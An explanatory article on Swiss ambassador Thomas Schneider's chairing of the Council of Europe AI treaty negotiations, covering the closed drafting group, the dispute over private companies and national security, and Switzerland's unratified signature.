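# Thomas Schneider's chairing of the Council of Europe AI treaty negotiations and Switzerland's path to ratification

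## The treaty, the committee and its Swiss chair

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe agreement to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), chaired the committee that negotiated it. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Switzerland signed the treaty on 27 March 2025 but has not ratified it, so the treaty does not bind Switzerland.

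Schneider chaired the committee for all its members, while a Swiss delegation represented Switzerland in the negotiations alongside delegations from 45 other member states. The Swiss government has signed the treaty but needs parliament's approval to ratify it.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

European governments founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has 46 member states and is based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union. All 27 EU countries belong to it, but so do Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights.

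The Council of Europe cannot legislate for its members. It drafts treaties that each state can choose to join, and countries outside Europe can often join too. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, names two earlier digital treaties that were taken up beyond Europe, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108+ on data protection. The Committee of Ministers, where member governments take the organisation's decisions, had that reach in mind when it made AI a priority in July 2019. In his slides for a Luxembourg conference, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Schneider (2024) also described the goal as a "global instrument, not just CoE member states".

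### From feasibility study to adopted text

Two committees worked on the treaty in succession. The Committee of Ministers set up the first, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), in September 2019. The Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) describes its task as examining whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 favoured a new framework convention over a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and leaves each state to work out the detail in its own law. A public consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses. Hoxtell reports broad support for a binding treaty, but disagreement over whether to regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be.

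The second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in January 2022 with a mandate to negotiate. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), allowed a binding instrument but did not require one. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) records that the CAI, at its first meeting, in Rome, unanimously recommended making the instrument legally binding and open to interested non-member states.

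The main dates, from the terms of reference, Schneider's slides and Hoxtell's chronology:

- 11 September 2019: CAHAI's mandate begins.
- December 2020: CAHAI publishes its feasibility study.
- December 2021: CAHAI publishes its "possible elements" of a legal framework, and its mandate ends.
- 4–6 April 2022: the CAI meets for the first time and elects Schneider as chair.
- 30 June 2022: delegations receive a first "zero draft".
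- January 2023: negotiations on the text begin in the CAI.
- 14 March 2024: the CAI adopts the text.
- 17 May 2024: the Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty.
- 5 September 2024: the treaty opens for signature in Vilnius.

The Committee of Ministers had asked for a text by 15 November 2023, so the CAI finished four months late. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, as did the European Union on behalf of its 27 members. Schneider gives the figure as 36 countries in his slides because he counts the EU's members individually.

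### Who sat in the committee, and who had a vote

Each of the 46 member states had one vote in the CAI, however many people it sent. Everyone else, including the EU as an institution and the observer states from outside the Council of Europe, could take part in the meetings but not vote. The EU's 27 member countries, however, held more than half the votes between them.

Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations. Five of them (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) have standing observer status with the Council of Europe, and the terms of reference added Israel by name. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page also lists Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana as observers, but the organisation does not count them among the countries that drafted the treaty.

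Other international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO had seats, as did 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Human Rights Watch were on the original list of observers, and Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that took part. Under the committee's rules of procedure, set out in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), any of them could make a proposal, but it could go to a vote only if a member state sponsored it. From 2023 the states worked on the wording in a drafting group closed to the NGOs and companies.

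Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, concludes that the European Commission and the United States dominated them, although neither had a vote.

### What the treaty requires

The treaty requires states to ensure that the development and use of AI respect seven principles, which the Council of Europe summary lists as human dignity and individual autonomy; equality and non-discrimination; privacy and data protection; transparency and oversight; accountability and responsibility; reliability; and safe innovation. States must also provide remedies, so that people affected by an AI system can get enough information to challenge a decision or the use of the system itself, and can complain to a competent authority. People should also know when they are dealing with a machine. States must have the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law assessed repeatedly over a system's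 life, act on the findings, and keep open the possibility of banning or suspending particular uses. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined the treaty, will review how they carry out these obligations.

The treaty's principles are deliberately broad, and it does not regulate any particular technology. Schneider said its aim was to make sure that existing protections also cover AI, without creating new substantive rights or weakening existing ones. The two hardest disputes in the negotiations were over how far the obligations should apply to private companies and to national security.

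### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join. Ratification is the later, formal act by which it consents to be bound, usually after parliament has approved the treaty and the government has worked out which laws have to change. Even then, the obligations begin only once the treaty is in force. The Framework Convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and a three-month waiting period.

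The treaty is some way from entering into force, which requires five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories (the EU and 20 states) and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

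The required number of member-state ratifications may be harder to reach than the overall number. In April 2026 Moldova, Canada and Israel reported efforts to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), but only Moldova is a member state. If all three ratified, the treaty would have four ratifications and still need two more from member states. A Swiss ratification would count towards both the overall and member-state totals.

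### Thomas Schneider

Schneider runs international affairs at OFCOM, the federal office responsible for telecommunications, media and much of Switzerland's digital policy. His title varies between documents. He is ambassador and vice-director of the office in the 2022 Rome attendance list, and Director of International Relations in his own 2024 slides. On the Council of Europe's website in 2026, he is "Head of International Relations" on the *Chair of the CDNET* page and co-director of international affairs elsewhere.

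He came to the AI talks from internet governance. Since 2003 he has coordinated Switzerland's follow-up to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, according to *Thomas Schneider*, a biography on an OECD conference site. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. During those years the US government gave up its oversight of the central registers of names and addresses, in what was called the "IANA stewardship transition". The speaker biography in the Council of Europe's *Algorithmic Age* (2026) credits him with negotiating the compromise on this transition, both among governments and with the other parties. Official biographies tend to favour their subjects, but the job did somewhat resemble the later one, because governments had to agree on a text in a forum where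 companies and civil society also had seats.

He was no newcomer in Strasbourg either. He chaired the Council of Europe's Steering Committee on Media and Information Society in 2018 and 2019 and was its vice-chair for the next two years. He also sat on CAHAI's bureau, the small group of members that helps a chair prepare meetings, and so knew the preparatory work from the inside. The CAI elected him in April 2022, with CAHAI's former chair, Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, as his deputy. (The 2026 biography dates his chairmanship from 2021, before the CAI existed. The election record and Schneider's own slides both have April 2022.)

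The rules limit a chair to a one-year term, renewable once, and two terms would have ended in April 2024. But the committee held no plenary between March and September, and Schneider stayed on until the September session. Members then chose Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish professor of constitutional law, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024).

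The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) succeeded it and elected the same two men to the same posts in April 2026. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital* (2025), CDNET looks after the treaty until the Conference of the Parties exists, and promotes signatures and ratifications. It also continues work on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems that the CAI took up alongside the treaty.

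Schneider has continued to promote the treaty. He held bilateral meetings about it around the India AI Impact Summit (Council of Europe, *Thomas Schneider, former Vice-Chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*). He also argued for putting the treaty into practice at a UN-backed forum on digital policy in Geneva (Council of Europe, *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum*, 2026).

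### What the chair could and could not do

A chair's formal powers under the Council of Europe's rules are modest. The Secretary General draws up the draft agenda in close consultation with the chair, and the committee adopts it. The chair conducts the meeting, can call to order a speaker who strays from the subject, and sums up the conclusions when he or she thinks it necessary. The power to sum up matters because a body that works by consensus needs somebody to state what its members have agreed.

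In Rome the committee also gave Schneider a power that chairs do not automatically have, by instructing him to prepare a draft of the legal instrument well before its next meeting. It invited delegations to send written comments on the draft. The negotiations therefore started from his draft rather than a text that one government or bloc had tabled.

Schneider could not push the treaty through by a vote, because the CAI was an ad hoc committee and such committees vote only on procedure. On substance they make unanimous recommendations or, failing that, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions. A chair could not get around this by calling a disputed point procedural, since classifying it that way takes two-thirds of the votes cast. (CDNET, as a steering committee, can decide by a two-thirds majority.) In principle, the CAI could have sent the Committee of Ministers a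 text over the objections of some members. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that had been outvoted would be less likely to sign.

A chair may also speak and vote as a national member unless his or her country has appointed an additional expert to the committee. The Council of Europe makes such an appointment easier by paying the expenses of two representatives from the chair's country instead of one. The attendance list for the Rome meeting named Schneider as both chair and head of the Swiss delegation, and Jürg Lindenmann, a legal adviser at the foreign ministry, also attended for Switzerland. Schneider could speak and vote for Switzerland while he held the chair only if Lindenmann did not count as an additional expert.

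## How Schneider ran the negotiations

Schneider circulated his zero draft in the summer of 2022. At the September plenary in Strasbourg, he went through it chapter by chapter and asked delegations for questions, preferably general ones, according to the Council of Europe's report. The zero draft was more specific than the final treaty. It included a right to human review of some AI decisions and defined practices that states might prohibit, including certain kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition. It also covered public and private providers and users of AI, as the European Commission noted in a proposal reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022).

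The secretariat then worked the comments of governments and observers into a revised zero draft. It finished only the week before the next plenary, in January 2023, and Schneider apologised for the short notice. He did not ask for comments on the substance yet, only whether the committee could work from this text. It agreed to do so from February. After that the work followed a cycle that Schneider and the secretariat had proposed, set out in the Council of Europe's January report:

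1. The plenary met with the observers present, and anyone could comment on the text or propose wording.
2. The drafting group, which only potential parties to the treaty could attend, negotiated the wording in private.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the plenary was to receive the new text and the reasons for the changes.
4. Everyone could comment and propose wording again, up to and during the next plenary.

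The drafting group worked through the chapters in an agreed order, starting with the final provisions in January and the preamble and Chapter VII in February. Hoxtell lists public releases of the revised zero draft in February 2023 and a consolidated working draft in July. In December the committee decided to publish the results of the second reading, which became the basis for the third and final reading, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2024).

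### The closed drafting group

The committee set up the closed drafting group in September 2022. The decision is usually dated to January 2023, when the committee refused to reverse it. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business observer, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States had proposed the closed group and that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour of it. The official report mentions only "some Delegations".

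ICC also disputes that the committee decided anything in September. It says the committee never formally approved the proposal by consensus, but the minutes then recorded it as approved. The Council of Europe's list of decisions, dated the last day of the September meeting, includes the drafting group, so the decision was probably not added later. But the list doesn't explain how Schneider established that the members agreed.

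On 4 January 2023, a week before the plenary, observer organisations including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Center for AI and Digital Policy challenged the arrangement in a letter. They asked to join the drafting group or at least to sit in on its meetings. The committee's bureau, chaired by Schneider, discussed the letter the next day and advised against reopening the decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2023).

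At the plenary, four member states supported letting the observers follow the drafting more closely. ICC names Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic. The UK and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and the other countries agreed. Hoxtell reports that the Commission had at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU member states sided with the UK and the US.

Schneider himself replied to the observers that the committee had already decided and that only its voting members could revise the decision. He added that the Council of Europe involves outsiders in its treaty-making without opening every discussion to them, and that these organisations had already contributed through CAHAI and their comments on the zero draft. He later gave a more practical reason in Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, from early 2024. Delegates needed "an environment they feel comfortable in", he said,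 because only then could they compromise and convince their governments that they had done everything possible. Officials told Hoxtell that they also wanted to work faster and to stop leaks. One leaked document was the restricted draft of 6 January 2023, which a group of academics obtained and discussed in *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*.

The committee had precedents both for closed drafting and for including civil society. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, described the cybercrime convention as the precedent for closed drafting. They contrasted it with the modernisation of the data protection convention, in which civil society took part.

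Because they were excluded from the drafting group, NGOs and companies could not hear governments' arguments or answer them before a compromise took shape. Participants told Swissinfo that NGOs then found it impossible to correct what governments had agreed. The drafting group's papers were confidential, which made it hard for organisations to consult their members, and the timetable left them little time to comment. Hoxtell found that civil society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure somebody had registered them.

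Civil society groups kept their seats in the plenary and the right to propose wording, and this had some effect. Hoxtell credits them with language on environmental impact in the explanatory report and with helping to secure the treaty's requirement for impact assessments, although Schneider's zero draft already had a chapter on the subject. A government participant also said the groups' arguments had influenced negotiating positions.

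Hickok and her co-authors argued that the closed group conflicted with the committee's terms of reference, and Hoxtell agrees. The terms called for "an inclusive consultation process" and, "where relevant", for strengthening the "meaningful participation of civil society", but neither phrase gives observers a right to attend the drafting. Their better argument is that a consultation with confidential texts and short deadlines was not very meaningful.

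### The EU's late mandate

Time was short partly because the EU could not yet negotiate in the autumn of 2022. Under EU law, only the Union can conclude an international agreement that may affect common EU rules, and the draft treaty overlapped heavily with the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. The Commission asked for a mandate in August 2022, and the EU's member governments granted it on 21 November.

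At the September plenary, therefore, the Commission and EU countries could ask questions about the zero draft but could not take an official position on it. This restriction applied to more than half of the committee's voting members during the first reading, while others were free to argue. Delegations from outside Europe in particular wanted the committee to treat the text as a potentially global instrument. Some delegations already suggested focusing on the public sector.

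The legal obstacle was real, but the Commission also used it to delay the talks. Hoxtell, whose interviewees include a Commission representative, writes that officials purposely slowed the talks until they had their mandate. Hickok and her co-authors go further, saying that the Commission told its delegates to slow the work until the AI Act was complete. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* describes a joint statement in which eight civil society organisations criticised the EU over the delay.

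The terms of reference provided for three plenaries in 2022 and four in 2023. The committee held two in 2022, since the one planned for 23–25 November did not take place, and six in 2023. Serious bargaining did not begin immediately after the mandate, because the committee spent much of the January plenary on working methods and on whether to adopt the revised draft as a basis. Hoxtell dates serious negotiations from spring 2023, which left little more than six months before the November deadline.

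In January the secretariat still aimed to finish by September. The EU called the timetable ambitious and, according to ICC, warned that the treaty might have to come after the AI Act. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and the treaty's final reading began the following month. The Council of Europe's terms of reference for 2024–25 moved the treaty deadline to 30 April 2024, and the committee met it six weeks early.

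Even with the extension, the pace was hard. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil society observer, called it "breakneck speed". Mario Hernández Ramos, who led the Spanish delegation and later succeeded Schneider as chair, said in a 2024 EuroDIG panel discussion, *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights*, that he had doubted the committee would finish in time.

Delegates still disagree about whether the wait was necessary. Hernández Ramos said on the same panel that there would have been no treaty without the AI Act. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, said the treaty hadn't needed the Act and that he had often argued this during the negotiations, to the Commission's displeasure.

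### The case for a flexible treaty

Schneider set out his view of the treaty in *Regulating AI and digital technologies*, a June 2024 essay for the London think tank Chatham House. He compares AI to engines. Countries have separate rules for the machines that engines power, the people who operate them, and fuel and infrastructure, and none has a single engine law. Road traffic rules vary between countries much more than air traffic rules do. He expects AI rules to develop in the same way, so he thinks an international treaty should fix a few binding principles and let each state apply them through its own law.

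His second argument is that a treaty with global reach had to "leave as much flexibility as possible for potential future parties". More flexibility would make more countries able and willing to join, provided that they still agreed on the core principles. European governments and NGOs, he writes, had to accept that they could not simply transfer a system built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court to the rest of the world.

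That flexibility required concessions. Hernández Ramos said at EuroDIG that some countries had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI but gave it up because others would not accept detailed international rules before they had national ones. Wolfgang Benedek, of the University of Graz, asked from the audience what a binding treaty added if states could implement it through company self-regulation. Fairchild answered that a limited treaty was better than none. Schneider had European support for this compromise. Hoxtell lists Germany, France and Spain, along with the Commission, among those who put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text.

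Schneider told Swissinfo that his mandate from the Council of Europe included taking a global approach. According to the article, however, the terms of reference nowhere require as many signatories as possible. That is true of the original terms of reference, which call for "a global view of the subject", to be obtained through consultation, and base the future text on the Council of Europe's own standards.

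But Schneider also had instructions beyond the terms of reference. On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to draw up a binding treaty "open to participation by non-member States", according to the text of the decision reproduced by EU Monitor. The terms for 2024–25 then added "other relevant international legal standards" to the Council of Europe standards on which the treaty should be based. Schneider therefore had a mandate to produce a treaty that countries outside Europe could join, but how much to concede to attract them was a matter of judgement that his instructions did not address.

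### Accusations of bias

The news site Euractiv quoted unnamed sources as saying that the chair and the secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations". The sources accused them of pushing the arguments of the US and other observer countries and setting aside opposing ones. Schneider told Swissinfo that this was unfair: "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention." He described himself as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express his own opinion. When in doubt, he said, he would rather add another amendment to the document, even one he was sure would fail.

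Complaints from all sides don't establish that Schneider was neutral, because a partial chair could attract them too. His public statements also show that he had an opinion on whether the convention should be European or global, a central question in the negotiations. At EuroDIG he recalled "hard fights" over it and said that he and the secretariat had been convinced that it was important to try for global reach. A global treaty meant, above all, one that the United States might sign. A chair who wanted that would tend to look receptive to American arguments even if he gave all delegations equal time and treated all amendments alike.

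Some evidence suggests that Schneider did not favour the American position. His zero draft covered private companies and listed practices to prohibit, although much of it came from CAHAI's earlier work. In a February 2024 interview with the Italian news agency ANSA, he described the dispute over companies without taking a side, and said only that national security exemptions were "sensitive but sometimes necessary".

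Several negotiators have since praised Schneider. Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024) reports that Allison Peters of the US State Department credited the treaty to his leadership, but praise from a US official does little to rebut a charge of favouring the US. Hernández Ramos's praise at EuroDIG is more persuasive because Spain had wanted a stronger text, though he had also served on Schneider's bureau. Schneider moderated both discussions.

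His nationality added to the suspicion, because the Swiss delegation preferred the American approach to private companies. That preference is not evidence of how he chaired, but his two roles were not easy to distinguish from outside. Swissinfo calls him the "Swiss chief negotiator", and the Council of Europe's attendance list for September 2022 again places him under Switzerland, next to an ambassador from the foreign ministry.

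The published papers are not enough to settle the matter. The secretariat, which faced the same accusation, wrote the meeting reports and did not name most delegations in them. The reports do show how Schneider handled the observers' complaint, because that happened in the plenary. He circulated their letter, let them speak, argued against them and left the decision to the voting members. The bargaining over the text took place in the drafting group, and the reports do not show which proposals he encouraged or let drop there.

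Euractiv also suggested a motive, that a Swiss diplomatic success might help Alain Berset, a former Swiss interior minister who was then a leading candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Berset declined to comment to Swissinfo. Schneider dismissed the idea, saying that he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years: "He probably wouldn't even recognise me." Berset won the post in June 2024, but the theory remains unproven. Other countries also wanted the treaty finished. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* page, the organisation's leaders had committed to finalising it "as a priority" at their Reykjavík summit in May 2023.

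## The compromise over private companies and national security

Schneider's 2022 zero draft covered private companies as well as public bodies. The United States objected from the beginning. It could accept binding rules for AI that governments use, or that companies use on a government's behalf, but not for the rest of the private sector. According to Hoxtell, the American negotiators could offer little more. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only under existing law. Its executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The administration could accept rules for government contractors because Congress had already authorised it to set terms for them.

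### The opt-in and opt-out models

In June 2023 Euractiv reported that the United States had proposed an opt-in model at a plenary in Strasbourg. By default, the treaty would apply only to AI that a state developed or used itself, or that others developed or used on its behalf. A state could declare, on joining or at any time afterwards, how far it would extend the treaty to private companies.

The United Kingdom, Canada and Israel also wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies, as Bertuzzi wrote in *Europe's Push to Regulate AI Accelerates*. He read the committee's mandate as requiring a treaty that covered both the public and private sectors, but its wording, "a binding legal instrument of a transversal character", is less definite.

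The European Commission preferred an opt-out model, in which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. It argued that AI could threaten human rights, democracy and the rule of law whoever used it, and that a treaty covering only the public sector would be too limited. The opt-out model also matched the EU's AI Act, which already imposed obligations on companies, so the EU would have had few new rules to write under either model.

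Britain, Canada and Japan made a more principled argument for the American position, saying that human rights conventions traditionally protect people from the state and not from other private parties. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Swissinfo that this view was outdated because, with AI, private companies pose the greatest threat.

Either model would have let a government keep its companies outside the treaty, at least for a time. An unnamed insider told Swissinfo that the Americans disliked the opt-out model because they would have had to "come clean" about exempting their companies. Hoxtell also thinks that Washington wanted to avoid the embarrassment. The administration probably also objected because it could not promise legislation from Congress, and by early 2024 the opt-out proposal allowed only a temporary exemption that states would review after a few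 years.

### From three options to a deadlock

The committee had not settled the matter by the end of its second reading. The draft of 18 December 2023 listed three options:

- **Option A** covered all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without distinguishing between public and private.
- **Option B** applied the treaty to public authorities and entities acting for them. For private entities, each state would only undertake "to take appropriate steps".
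- **Option C** covered both sectors but set a lower standard for the private one. States would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for public bodies, and would "address progressively risks and impacts" from private entities.

None of the options included a declaration like the one the United States had proposed in June.

The plenary of 23–26 January 2024 was supposed to bring the sides together but ended in stalemate. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the law firm Akin, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Only the United Kingdom had a vote. The drafting group was now working with an opt-out and an opt-in version. The opt-in version had become slightly stronger since June, because governments would "seek to ensure"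 that adequate measures were in place for the private sector, though Swissinfo read those words as unenforceable.

Swissinfo reported that the Swiss delegation favoured the opt-in model but did not say why. The delegation, one of 46 with a vote, took this position separately from Schneider's work as chair.

Both sides also lobbied from outside the negotiations. On 24 January, during the plenary, American industry groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding standards for private industry. The groups were the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. They argued that the United States would be surrendering regulatory authority to an unelected European body and endangering its lead in AI, and complained that the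 EU's technology laws already discriminated against American companies.

Swissinfo suggests that the American position was a response to industry pressure. The letter cannot have prompted it, because the United States had proposed the opt-in model more than seven months earlier. The companies with seats in the committee were also fairly quiet. Hoxtell found that they expected few new obligations from the treaty and that their attendance fell considerably after the committee released its July 2023 draft.

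More than 90 NGOs and academics signed an open letter asking governments to cover both the public and private sectors. One signatory, the Zurich political scientist Karsten Donnay, told Swissinfo that the treaty should "either include everyone or no one". Another, Tarek Naguib of the Swiss NGO Humanrights.ch, welcomed the attempt to reach beyond Europe but thought exempting companies would signal that human rights were negotiable. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch warned of "a blank check for Big Tech".

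When the final round began in March, the United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, still wanted to exclude private companies, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. Negotiators dropped the Commission's temporary opt-out during that round, but the Commission persuaded them that every state should have to explain how it would deal with private companies.

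### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the treaty divides AI activities into two groups. The first covers activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, and states must apply the whole treaty to it. The explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, interprets this group broadly to include public bodies at every level, from municipalities to supranational institutions, and companies that provide public services or work under a government contract. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best guide to what the negotiators meant.

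For all other private actors, each state "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do so in either of two ways:

- It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain nearly all the substantive rules, including those on non-discrimination, transparency, remedies and risk assessment.
- It can take "other appropriate measures".

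A state must declare its choice under Article 3 when it signs or ratifies, and it may amend the declaration at any time. The negotiators expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as they regulated the private sector further, but Article 3 does not require this. It also does not prevent a state from switching from full application to other measures.

The phrase "other appropriate measures" leaves states largely free to choose how they meet their binding duty to address the risks. According to the explanatory report, a state must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it does not necessarily need new legislation. It can rely on existing laws, administrative measures or voluntary ones.

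A state cannot escape this duty by entering a reservation, a statement that it will not apply part of a treaty. Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states whose constituent states or regions have powers of their own. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each state must also report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about both public and private actors. The conference can discuss a weak report and make recommendations, but the treaty does not provide for a court or penalties.

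### An example: ranking job applicants

A public office might use an AI system to rank job applicants, and a private firm might later use the same system. The explanatory report lists staff recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

Any of the models would cover the public office. The state would need measures to assess the system for risks such as discrimination and to document its use. A rejected applicant would have to be able to complain to a competent authority and to get enough information to contest the decision. The same would apply if the office paid a recruitment company to run the system.

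The models differ only for the private firm:

| | Public office | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in model (June 2023) | The treaty applies | No obligation, unless the state extends the treaty to companies |
| Opt-out model | The treaty applies | The treaty applies, unless the state exempts companies |
| Final text | The treaty applies | The state must address the risks, by applying Chapters II to VI or by other appropriate measures |

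Under the final text, the protection of the firm's applicants therefore depends on their country's declaration. If the state has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI, it must give them the same protection as applicants to the public office. If it has chosen other measures, it might rely on its existing employment discrimination law, plus official guidance or a voluntary industry code. An applicant might still have a good claim under national law, but the treaty would not guarantee access to the information needed to bring it. The state would still have to address the risk of discrimination in some way and report on how it did so, whereas the American proposal of June 2023 would have allowed it to ignore the firm entirely.

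### Did the opt-in model win?

Hoxtell writes that "the opt-in approach prevailed". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs agreed in its National Law Review article *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, but also concluded that neither side had clearly won.

The treaty's detailed rules apply to private companies only if a state chooses to apply them, and a state can decline to do so indefinitely. This was the main American demand.

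Every party must address the risks from private companies and make a declaration, so it would be wrong to say that a state has no obligations regarding those companies until it opts in. The wording also became firmer during the talks, from no duty in the American proposal of June 2023 to "seek to ensure" in January 2024 and "shall address" in March. The final clause is closer to the December options than to the June proposal. It separates public from private, as Option B did, and takes the words "risks and impacts" from Option C but omits "progressively". It also makes the declaration compulsory, whereas the United States had wanted it to be optional.

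The Council of Europe announced in May 2024 that the treaty covers the private sector and offers "two ways of complying" (reprinted by the Center for AI and Digital Policy in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). This description is closer to the treaty's text than the claim that companies are exempt, but it makes the two ways sound more equal than they are, since only one commits a state to the treaty's detailed rules.

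### National security

The sides were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, and the EU did not.

American officials reasoned that the treaty might become a global standard. If it covered security uses of AI, Hoxtell explains, a government that does not respect human rights would have to accept limits on those uses to join. They had China in mind. They also thought that democracies should not use national security to exempt themselves from their own rules.

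The Commission could not agree to this. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states insisted that national security was their own responsibility under the EU treaties, and the final AI Act exempted it. They also did not give the Commission a mandate to include it in the Council of Europe treaty. The United States eventually gave way. This gap in the treaty is therefore mainly the EU's doing, although critics often blame Washington for weakening the text.

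The final text does not require a state to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exemption comes "with the understanding that" these activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Hoxtell counts this wording as a success for civil society, but it is looser than some of the December alternatives, which exempted only "essential" security interests, and only "if" the state complied with international law.

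The explanatory report is stricter than the treaty's wording might suggest. According to the report, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, and must be necessary and proportionate where the state's existing human rights obligations require it. NGOs had asked for something close to this in September 2023 as an alternative to leaving national security out of the treaty. These limits, however, come from other human rights treaties that already bind the states. An intelligence service that uses AI must respect those treaties, but the new treaty's rules on risk assessment, documentation and complaints need not apply to it.

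The exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, so it can also cover a private company doing security work. The treaty still applies to ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. If a system has both security and other uses, the treaty applies to the other uses. National defence is excluded unconditionally, a rule the negotiators took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use or its testing could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

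### The Parliamentary Assembly's objections

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on each draft treaty before the Committee of Ministers adopts it. It approved its opinion on the AI treaty unanimously on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The Assembly welcomed the treaty but called the separate approach to the private sector "a significant loophole", because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when ratifying it, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would raise standards over time.

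PACE also proposed amendments that would let states restrict the treaty for national security or defence only where this was necessary and in line with human rights law, and that would add an article on health and the environment. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with defence still outside its scope and no separate article on health and the environment.

### Who has signed and ratified

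The usual defence of the compromise, which Schneider also made, is that fewer countries would have signed a stricter treaty. The signatures support this argument, since all five governments that had threatened to stay out have signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025. Uruguay followed in September 2025. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Among Council of Europe members, the EU signed for its 27 states, and 15 member states outside the EU have also signed. Only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The most recent signatories in Overheid.nl's October 2026 register are Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, all of which signed in 2026.

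Ratification has gone much more slowly. The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the treaty, which needs four more ratifications to enter into force. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The member governments approved the ratification on 21 April in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU completed it at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Even if the other four ratifications had all arrived in December 2026, the three-month waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 April 2027.

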